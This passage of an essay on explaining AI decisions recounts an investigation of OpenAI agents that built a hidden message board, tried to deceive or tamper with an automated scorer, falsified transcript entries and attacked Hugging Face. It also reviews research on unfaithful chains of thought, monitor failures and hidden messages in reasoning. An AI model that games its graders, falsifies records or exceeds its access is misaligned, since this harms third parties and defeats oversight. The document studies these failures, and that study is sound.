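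The lawyer could question the firm's agents too. But an agent started a year later would know about the purchase only from the log, so it would have to interpret it much as the lawyer does. If the firm had saved the original agent's state, the lawyer could question that agent, but its answer would be more of the same kind of text that is in dispute.

### Should machines have to explain more?

Zerilli and colleagues consider it sufficient to explain a decision in terms of beliefs and aims. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) describes how such an explanation of a hiring committee's decision would cite what the members believed about the candidates and their goal of finding the right one. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard, arguing that this kind of explanation is sometimes insufficient and sometimes unavailable for machines.

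Günther and Kasirzadeh use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, to show that explaining a decision by beliefs and goals can be insufficient. The crash killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the plane's stabilizing software a wrong reading of its angle, and the software pushed the nose down. We could say that the system believed the plane was climbing and decided to correct it, but this leaves out the most important fact, that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behavior sometimes needs a similar explanation. When a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder and not a wish to insult. But nobody can yet trace most human beliefs to the wiring of the brain, whereas engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm. They argue that this control makes us more responsible for algorithms' decisions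 than for other people's, and so justifies a higher standard for algorithms.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations by reasons can be unavailable for what they call proper black boxes. An image classifier might recognize dogs by multiplying and dividing certain pixel values in a combination that matches nothing people have a word for. Günther and Kasirzadeh follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief only if attributing that belief to it helps predict what it will do. If no belief that we can put into words predicts the classifier's behavior, we can't explain its output by its reasons and have to explain it by how the classifier works.

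In the 500 purchases, the agents' stated reasons do badly on Dennett's test, even though agents write in sentences and so look like better candidates for beliefs than an image classifier does. Knowing that the agents cited price last week and a warranty this week wouldn't help anyone guess their next choice, but knowing the layout of the next two bids would. The agents' tendency to favor tables is at least easy to describe. If they responded instead to some mixture of wording, length and order that has no name, their choices would be much harder to describe, more like the dog classifier's.

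The plane crash argument supports the sceptics less. It justifies a higher standard for machines partly because engineers can inspect them more easily than brains, which is close to what the optimists believe. It also fits conventional software better than language models. An engineer can find the single sensor in a design, but knowing how many layers a model has doesn't explain why it tends to use tables.

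### Understanding people from the inside

The remaining advantage of committees is that the people who read their minutes are also human. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that to understand people as rational agents we have to re-enact their thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Karsten Stueber's argument for this, which is that a belief counts as someone's reason only against the background of their other relevant thoughts. We have no general theory of which thoughts are relevant in a given situation, so we find out by imagining ourselves in it. Someone who reads that the chair had dealt with A for years, and that the meeting ran late on a Friday, can imagine loyalty and impatience as reasons even if the minutes mention neither. Readers of a language model's transcript can't draw on similar experience, because they have never been a language model.

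But imagining yourself in the chair's place tells you what you would have done. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, thought that empathy could at most suggest an explanation, which then needed other support. Empathy also works less well the more the other person's commitments differ from your own.

People also overrate how well they understand other people's decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. The averages were 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. When other participants had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding, the averages were 3.22 and 3.03, so most of the judge's advantage disappeared. Recruiters kept more of their advantage, averaging 3.74 after the explanation against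 2.94 for a hiring algorithm. In an experiment on radiologists, the illusion shrank when participants first described how they differed from a radiologist, which suggests that they had been projecting their own thinking onto the radiologist. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, also found that people have an illusory understanding of how human doctors decide.

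These ratings measure how confident people feel about strangers in general. A lawyer who has read a committee's emails and questioned its members may do better. Still, a reader's feeling that they understand the chair is weak evidence of the chair's reasons. The same caution applies to an AI organization's transcripts, because agents write so much like people that readers may project motives onto them too.

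### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Does the agents' written reasoning contain the considerations that made the difference to their decisions?
2. Can an outsider with a realistic amount of time, and perhaps the help of analysis agents, understand a record of that size?
3. How much of a committee's reasoning can anyone recover from its papers and its members?
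4. Do agents and people write and say the same things when they know that someone may read the record?

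## What investigators could and could not recover from 1,300 agent transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside investigators read the agents' transcripts, including the raw chains of thought. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned and why they distrust parts of their own analysis. Nobody had designed the group as an organization, but its members divided up work and made joint decisions. The inquiry therefore gives some idea of how much an outsider can learn from transcripts about why such a group acted.

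### The attack and the inquiry

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a string called the flag as proof. In an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, the flaw cannot be used this way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of July 8, one of them started a message board inside the system that agents used to install software. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag in the intended way, although OpenAI ran no such check. So they began joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, and on July 11 they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to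 look for clues about how the scorer worked. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut out the last of them, they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and a dump of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of files. The investigators pieced together about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

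Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, or even in six months, so analysis agents did most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. The investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

### Events, orders and small decisions

The investigators reconstructed the sequence of events in detail. On July 9 the agent that had founded the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. On July 10 another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents stopped their own work to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90 percent took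 part.

The investigators also established who gave orders to whom. The newcomer, called PHASEONE[big] in the report (the brackets mark a redaction), became the main coordinator of the cheating projects. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that led back to PHASEONE[big]. Nian and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to connect an action to everyone behind it. The investigators could do much of that here, even though nobody had designed the group to be audited.

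Some individual decisions are as easy to follow as those in the invented supplier case. One team of agents kept a shared file that only one agent, B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Another agent, D, considered in its chain of thought whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing, and recalled that a third agent had once waited a while and then stepped in. D announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file from its own copy. When B came back, it thanked D. Minutes of a human meeting would probably have recorded only that D restored the file.

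In another case, an agent discovered that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get into a system. The first agent then wrote "Clear VETO, do not email" in its chain of thought and seems to have dropped the idea. The veto may well be the reason, since it came between the proposal and the change of mind. But the first agent had raised the same worry before it asked anyone, so it might have dropped the idea anyway.

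### Why they attacked

Investigators wanted to know why hundreds of agents joined the attack. They had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason those agents expressed.

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
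| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags overlap heavily. There are 367 in total, nearly four per agent, and at least 86 agents must have had both of the two most common tags. So we can't tell from the table which consideration was decisive. When the analysis agent had to pick one primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the tags carefully.

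The investigators had evidence beyond the tags for concluding that the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer. The agents could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would not have helped them much. This argument rests on what the agents knew and did, so it would persuade even someone who distrusted their chains of thought.

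Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong when the investigation began, including her belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. She had also assumed that the reports of agents leaving notes for each other were garbled, or described agents occasionally coming across each other's files. She learned from the transcripts and the board that what happened was much stranger than she could have worked out from the outside.

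Many agents had no definite plan for how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and then helped direct the attack, had reasoned that old logs might contain something useful even if every earlier attempt had failed. Often the motive is best described as a vague hope of finding something to share with the board.

The agents also recorded, as few committees would, that they were doing something wrong or at least unintended. Analysis agents that checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts found this often, and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. A search of all the transcripts found 3 to 6 real cases of an agent thinking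 of alerting a human, but none of those agents did so.

### What remained unexplained

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. The eleven agents that an analysis agent had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, because none had discussed many agents running out of budget at once, but they didn't check the ends of those transcripts to confirm this. The shutdown also made the motive harder to establish. The agents probably never got the chance to submit their answers as planned, so nobody could check their stated plans against what they finally did.

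The investigators also could not explain several important beliefs. Some agents thought that Hugging Face's computers might be running the programs they had to break into, which was one reason for PHASEONE[big]'s interest in the attack. The investigators could not determine where this idea came from or whether the agents had good grounds for it. They are also not sure why agents that took such care over what the scorer would see in their actions seemed to assume that it would not read their reasoning. They suggest that the agents picked up this habit in training or from reading about ExploitGym. If it came from training, no transcript would explain it.

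The messages were hard to read. The board's first real message was a string of capitals and underscores ending in "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that the agent could not use its assigned flaw because nothing in the program used the faulty output. Other agents seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Human readers needed the surrounding transcript, and even then they could not understand some phrases. The published report uses angle brackets to mark places where the investigators were unsure what part of a chain of thought meant. The agents were still writing more or less in English, but their shorthand suggests that a complete log could still be unreadable to anyone who had not shared their work.

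The biggest gap is that the investigators could not establish why the agents cooperated so readily. Agents often helped others when it did nothing for their own task, and some ended their own runs to get information for the group. OpenAI's terms for the investigation excluded how this behavior arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the behavior, but the investigators could not follow this up.

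The transcripts would not have settled that question in any case. The most direct test would have been to replay the moment when an agent first saw the board and change one thing, such as whether its task was possible or whether other agents had already joined the attack. The investigators couldn't do this for about 95 percent of the agents, which were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and placed under restricted access. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't run the model either. The other 5 percent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that the investigators could run, but they used it to analyze the transcripts.

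### How complete and how honest the record was

To measure how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them. For six more it identified a likely author but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or because a crash and restart had wiped part of it. The remaining message had no identifiable author. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. A small amount of communication took place elsewhere, including on outside services, and most of that is missing.

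This test was possible because messages appear both on the board and in the transcript of the agent that wrote them. A designed AI organization could run the same check routinely. If a message appears in another agent's transcript but not in its author's, somebody has lost or removed part of the author's log.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run, but none for individual actions. This is a serious defect because the order of events can rule out a stated reason, as in the supplier case. OpenAI considered it infeasible to restore the times, so the investigators estimated them from the moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a command's output. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbors, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine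 hours off. The known times cluster together, so this test makes the method look more accurate than it is. The estimates are probably good enough to order most events on a busy afternoon, but not to establish the order of two actions a few minutes apart where a transcript has few known times.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, also contain entries that the agents falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and fairly obvious tests. In the chains of thought they read, the agents were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers, but human readers used the same transcripts. The investigators found no successful attempt to rewrite older entries by July 13, though many agents wanted to, and at least 20 percent expressed a clear interest in some form of tampering.

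The true number of falsified transcripts is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. A more skillful falsification might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues argue that the gap between the crude tests they saw and an undetectable forgery is wide, and that they would expect to have seen attempts of middling quality in between. That argument is reasonable for these agents over these five days, but less reassuring for agents that are better at falsifying transcripts.

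The protections against later edits that Nian and colleagues recommend would not solve this problem, because these entries were false from the start. A reliable log would have to record agents' actions from somewhere the agents can't reach, and the July agents had been steadily extending their access. OpenAI has said that by July 19 they had administrator access to a group of machines running the system that held the board. OpenAI's copy of the board dates from July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any way that mattered, but they can't rule it out.

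### The readers' mistakes

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to understand, and often buried the most important findings. The investigators tried to check this work by hand but had to defer to it to a substantial extent. Some of the errors they caught had gone unnoticed for a while:

- An analysis agent prepared an early draft of a figure and missed a large amount of the data.
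- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- One agent, set loose to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not stand up, along with a few that did.
- A classifier that sorted messages by project could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tampering with the scorer, so the investigators merged the two.

One mistake was more worrying because it affects how an outsider would judge the agents' reasons. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's write-up never made clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the write-up, suggested that it might have made the behavior sound *worse* than it was, since the behavior had been approved on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the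 point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that it chose flattering examples and exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have, and they admit that their method offered no protection if it had lied. One of them later wrote, in a post archived by the newsletter The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage. That is compatible with their earlier admission, which a court would probably care about more.

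Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they had only days, and they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI help. Because they relied on that help, they trust their understanding of this incident less than their understanding of simpler ones that people can check by hand.

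Relying on analysis agents should lower confidence in some findings more than others. The investigators could look up the messages behind the orders traced from one agent to another. The split of motives into 60 and 30 percent rests on an unchecked judgment about text that the investigators found ambiguous. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends on a search that could have missed rare cases, run by a model that tended toward charitable interpretations.

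### What changed as the data grew

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. It then invited the investigators back twice, providing more data on the last visit, and the report changed substantially each time.

| | July 29–31 | August 5–6 | August 15–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Message board | About 150,000 entries; all 1.2 million arrived late on the last day | 1.2 million entries | 1.2 million entries |
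| Share of the agents' activity in the transcripts | Unknown at the time | About 30 percent | A little over 90 percent |
| What the investigators could conclude | No confident conclusions | The kinds of messages and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was | Who wrote what, how the large projects developed, and the falsified entries |

The 30 percent figure emerged only because the investigators tested their data, 285 long transcripts that would otherwise have looked sufficient. On their second visit, they traced a sample of messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could match only 3 to a sender in the transcripts they had. OpenAI searched harder and matched 6, then repeated the exercise on about 300 messages and matched a quarter.

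The early set was also skewed because OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the break-in, which over-represented agents at moments that already seemed important. The last set came from a search for any agent that had touched the board. An outsider who receives only a selected set, like emails chosen by a company's lawyers, may not know that it was selected.

With the smaller set, the investigators got some basic facts wrong. They mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name that appeared all over the board, for a stage in one of the group's projects. The name usually belonged to the group's most important coordinator. They were also unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent. Once they could trace nearly every message to its author, they found that it usually did.

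An earlier search for deception missed the falsified entries, and Cotra recalls that the investigators found them on the second-to-last day. If the inquiry had ended after its second visit, the published report would have described the agents' reasoning in some detail and treated the transcripts as honest, and the investigators would have had no reason to be less confident.

After all this, the investigator whose post The Code has archived claimed "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics. The investigators were much better able to describe what hundreds of agents tended to think than to establish why a particular agent did a particular thing. For example, one agent deliberated at length over whether to wreck its own task to help the group, and the investigators could not confirm whether it did so.

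### The terms of access

OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. The inquiry had to answer seven agreed questions, which covered the models that took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. The questions did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, what the agents might have done in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. METR had already proposed that such inquiries examine the first two of these topics, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's broader case for such inquiries.

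Soon after publication, critics objected that the dates were arbitrary, that the team was too small and had too little time, and that the investigators could not access the key model. Some refused to call the report independent because the investigators relied on OpenAI for the data, the computing credits and any invitation to the next inquiry. Others disliked using a model to investigate an incident in which it had taken part.

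Wijk and colleagues concede that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgments about wording and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and they took no payment apart from the credits. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. OpenAI widened their access when they reported gaps, but it was slow to hand over the broader data, which it said would take substantial time to put together.

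The terms limited the investigators' ability to explain the events of July 8 to 13 more than their ability to describe them. The investigators could test whether they had most of the transcripts for those days, but they could not see how the agents' habit of cooperating began. OpenAI said at a security conference in early August that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6. It is dated June 26 and already shows an agent coming across a board where others were helping one another. OpenAI says it wiped that board when it replaced the system on July 6.

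Redaction created a second problem for everyone except the investigators. The investigators read raw chains of thought, and their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and paraphrases replace some of the others. Readers of the public report therefore get a processed account instead of the reasoning text, which is the situation Li and colleagues warned about. When they read a paraphrase in which an agent worries whether something is ethical, they have to trust both the analysis agent that found the passage and the investigators who rewrote it.

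### Other accounts of the same days

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compares the outside investigators' 91-page report with OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day. OpenAI's is a technical post-mortem of the attack, while the outside investigators concentrated on how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated. OpenAI drew on the outside investigators' findings, and they had not seen its report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be.

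Hugging Face's timeline offers a better check because it comes from the target of the attack. Wijk and colleagues relied on it and on OpenAI's timeline for some technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reports that it cut the agents off on July 13. The transcripts fit this account. Agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working, one supposed that the service was overloaded, and another told the board that its access was dead. Neither record alone would show both what Hugging Face did and how the agents interpreted it.

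Published accounts of the inquiry differ on the dates it covered. Fortune gives its scope as July 7 to 13, as does Greenblatt (2026) in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to the full report, OpenAI set June 26 as the start, but virtually all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The discrepancy is harmless, but it shows that a summary can omit a detail its author knows.

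### How far this stands in for a designed AI organization

By July 13 the group had many of the features of an organization, including coordinators, recruiters, specialized teams, personal mailboxes, rules for holding or vetoing an action, and digital signatures, which agents introduced after a case of mistaken identity. But it differed from a firm like the one in the supplier example, and some of the differences made it more legible while others made it less so.

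In some respects the record was worse than it would have to be in an organization designed to be audited. A firm can timestamp every action, verify the sender of every message, prevent agents from changing their own logs, and preserve the model so that an auditor can replay a decision. OpenAI had done none of this for the message board because it had not intended to create one. The group was also enormous and chaotic, and many of its members had good reason to want a misleading log. A purchasing department of 100 agents doing ordinary work might be much easier to follow.

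In other respects the investigators' job was easier than usual. Nearly all the agents were copies of two models, with the same kind of task and roughly the same goal, which makes a general account of their motives possible. They wrote freely about cheating and hardly ever seemed to consider that a person might read it. The attack was also so conspicuous that everyone knew which week to examine, whereas a biased choice between two suppliers would not stand out in this way. OpenAI had strong reasons to find out what had happened and could lend nine researchers and $400,000 of computing. B's lawyer can't count on the firm that rejected B to do the same.

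The investigators also asked a different kind of question from B's. They wanted to know why 700 agents did something extraordinary, and a motive shared by most of them was enough for an answer, whereas B wants to know why it lost one contract. The closest comparisons in the July transcripts are the restored file and the vetoed email. In both cases the agents concerned wrote down short reasons at the time, but few people would have thought of looking there if an analysis agent had not pointed out the two cases.

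## Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The July investigators couldn't replay most of the agents they studied, so they couldn't check whether those agents had acted on the reasons in their transcripts, such as the veto of a planned email. Researchers who study single models can check this, and for several years they have relied on one basic experiment.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

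The experiment uses multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see when an answer changes.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer. Repeating both versions many times makes this more certain.
4. Read the reasoning and check whether it mentions the hint.

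Readers of an ordinary transcript have to guess at the operative reason. Here the researchers know it, because they put it there.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a biasing feature of a prompt could sway a model that never mentioned it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often left the hint out of their reasoning, and for some kinds of hint they mentioned it as little as 25 percent of the time.

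Young's own experiment is much larger. He gave 12 models 498 exam questions, asking each question with six kinds of misleading hint in turn, including a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer and leaked information. In 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

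| Where the words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A complete transcript makes the hint easier to detect. The final answers alone contained a trace of it in a third of the cases, while the answers and chains of thought together contained one in 88 percent. The gap was among the widest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, whose reasoning contained a trace of the hint in 93 percent of 819 cases and whose answers never did. Responses were most likely to mention the hint in both the reasoning and the answer when it came from a professor, and 59 percent of those responses did so. When the hint was leaked information, most responses mentioned it only in the chain of thought.

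The 88 percent figure is probably too high. Words on Young's list such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" often appear in exam reasoning that has nothing to do with a hint. A model that writes "the professor suggests C, but I'll work it out myself" and then picks C also counts as having acknowledged the professor, though it has misdescribed the professor's influence. The list can also miss acknowledgments, since a model may refer to the hint in other words. By keyword, only 2.4 percent of responses to the professor hints left the hint out, but when Young had another AI model judge nearly the same responses in a companion study, it rated only 53.9 percent of them faithful. He reports elsewhere that the choice of judging method alone can change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

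Young also counted every response that gave the hinted wrong answer as having followed the hint. Some of those models would presumably have made the same mistake without the hint, and in those cases there was no influence to report.

### How often the text ought to mention an influence

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* deals with that last problem by borrowing a measure from epidemiology, the excess fraction. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs that give a certain answer when the suspected influence is present, and *p*₀ the share when it is absent. Then

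*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

is the smallest fraction of those answers that the influence must have helped to produce. It is a minimum because the influence may also have been at work in runs that would have come out the same way without it.

In the replays of the invented supplier case, the firm chose A in 150 of 200 runs when the file listed A first and in 58 of 200 when it listed B first. So *R* = (0.75 − 0.29) / 0.75 = 0.61, and list order helped to produce at least 92 of A's 150 wins. If the transcripts faithfully reported the reasoning, at least 92 of them would mention the order. The paper divides the share of transcripts that mention the influence by *R* and caps the result at 1. The firm scores 0 because none of the 150 transcripts mentioned the order. It would have scored 0.5 if 46 of them had.

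The score describes a set of transcripts, not any single one. The experiment can't tell which 92 of the 150 wins were partly due to the order, so the paper makes no claims about individual responses. B's lawyer might still be satisfied with 61 percent, since a civil court usually asks what is more likely than not.

### Influences that need no working out

In a 2025 reply to the Anthropic study, Von Arx and colleagues at METR argued that written reasoning can be highly informative to a monitor even when hint experiments show it to be unfaithful. The hints in those experiments are very easy to use. A model can take a professor's word for an answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint, and the omission tells us little about what it would write if it were planning something difficult.

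Emmons and colleagues argued that the experiments in which models left out an influence on their answers used questions the models could have answered without a chain of thought, so the text may have been a rationalization of an answer the model had already computed. In their own tests, where the model needed the text, monitors missed almost nothing. This agrees with the working-memory argument of Korbak and colleagues, and it suggests that investigators can trust the text when the decision was hard.

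The rule is too simple. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* describes tasks on which a model had less than a 1 percent chance of answering correctly without writing out its reasoning. Even on those tasks, some facts about a case influenced the answer but hardly ever appeared in the reasoning. The models were fairly small ones from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the influences were ordinary facts, so the result doesn't show that a model could hide a plot. It does show that a model can need written reasoning for one part of a task and still be influenced through another part.

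The paper gives the example of a model diagnosing a patient. The model may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units, which takes several written steps. Once it has done so, the patient's age can enter in a single forward pass, meaning one run through the model's layers, which produces one token. The text was necessary for the diagnosis, and the age never needed to appear in it. The paper therefore separates four levels:

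- At level 0 the model could have answered without any written reasoning.
- At level 1 it needed the text to reach the answer, but the influence could enter separately, as the patient's age does here.
- At level 2 the influence is bound up with the necessary reasoning and can't be applied apart from it, perhaps because it tilts many steps slightly.
- At level 3 the model has to spend a run of consecutive forward passes mainly on the influence itself.

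The paper found omissions at the first three levels and suggests that text becomes reliable only at the last level, when the run is long enough. The near-perfect results of Emmons and colleagues probably came from that level.

For an AI organization, this considerably narrows the working-memory argument. Agents drawing up a production plan with hundreds of interdependent parts would have to write pages of reasoning, but a bias toward the first-listed supplier could still affect one comparison without being mentioned. The argument still applies to elaborate fraud, because agents would probably have to write out how to route a payment past three checks.

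### Reasoning that comes after the decision

Even when the written reasoning mentions the right considerations, they may appear too late to affect the answer. According to Young, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers, to detect when the model had settled on an answer. Models often settled early and then kept producing text that looked like deliberation. Young also reports that Ye and colleagues (2026) found that tokens lose influence over the answer between 70 and 85 percent of the way through the reasoning.

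Timestamps can rule out reasons that were logged after a decision. A probe of this kind could do the same within one chain of thought. If the coordinating agent had settled on A by its second paragraph, the discussion of failure rates in its ninth could explain why it stuck with A, but not why it chose A.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide unfaithful reasoning into three kinds and match each with a test. In the first, the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it, which researchers can look for by planting hints. In the second, the model needs to write because each extra token gives it more computation, but the words have little to do with what it computes. Researchers test for this by cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it and checking whether the answer gets worse. Lanham and colleagues did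 this in 2023 and found that models could often reach the right answer anyway. In the third, the model hides a message in its choice and order of words. Paraphrasing the text would destroy the message, so a drop in performance afterward would reveal it.

No single test detects all three, and most studies run only one. A firm's agents could pass the hint test and still write filler.

### Looking inside the model

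If the written reasoning is suspect, an investigator with the model's weights can examine the computation instead by recording activations, the thousands of numbers that the model's layers produce for every token. Two case studies by Li and colleagues show how much this can currently establish, and why evidence that reasoning is faithful must be kept separate from evidence that a monitor can use it.

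In one study, a DeepSeek model examined 200 pieces of code for security flaws and wrote an analysis of each. The researchers fed each analysis back through the model, recorded the activations, and trained probes to tell whether the analysis had identified a flaw, traced the data or judged whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a classifier given only the text did about as well. The model had just read the analysis, so its activations reflected the contents. The probes had no greater advantage over the text classifiers when the model reread its own analysis than when it read one by a larger model.

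Li and colleagues therefore held the pattern of activations that the probe associated with identifying a flaw at its average value while the model worked on 59 cases. The model's verdict changed in 15 of them, compared with between 5 and 11 when they did the same to random patterns. The flaw also disappeared from the written analysis in 13 of the 27 cases where it had previously appeared. These differences are modest, and the one for verdicts is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, but they are some evidence that what the model wrote was connected to what decided its answer.

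They then gave the analyses to a jury of three OpenAI models, along with the code, the model's answer and the correct answer. Even with this information, the jury put the analysis in the right category (correct, partly correct or incorrect) only 42 percent of the time, when calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent. Across three models' analyses, it recognized only 4 of the 34 that were wrong. In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which is false because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. A human expert given the same material rejected it, and in general agreed much more closely with the original human graders than the jury did.

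There was some reason to think the reasoning was faithful, yet these monitors learned little from it. Someone who had seen only the jury's results might have blamed the text rather than the monitors.

The other study had the opposite result. Li and colleagues told models that an authority favored a certain answer, and a monitor correctly distinguished the cases in which the answer had changed from those in which it hadn't. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the written reasoning was the real reasoning. The researchers then ran seven kinds of analysis on the model's internals and found no small set of numbers that carried the authority's influence. They note that one may still exist, or that the influence may be real but spread thinly through the whole computation.

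An investigator who looked inside the coordinating agent for the reason it chose A would be in much the same position. Replay could prove that it prefers the first-listed name without anyone being able to locate that preference inside the agent.

A less demanding test is whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 frontier models and found that the explanations do help, which they call "a positive case for faithfulness". Help with prediction is closer to what an outsider wants from a reason than any fact about activations. The finding is also more compatible with the sceptics' 500 invented purchases than it may seem, because explanations can be useful on average and still be useless for predicting a particular habit that nobody has thought to ask about.

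### How reasoning can leave the text

All of this assumes that there is written reasoning to examine. It could shrink or disappear in several ways.

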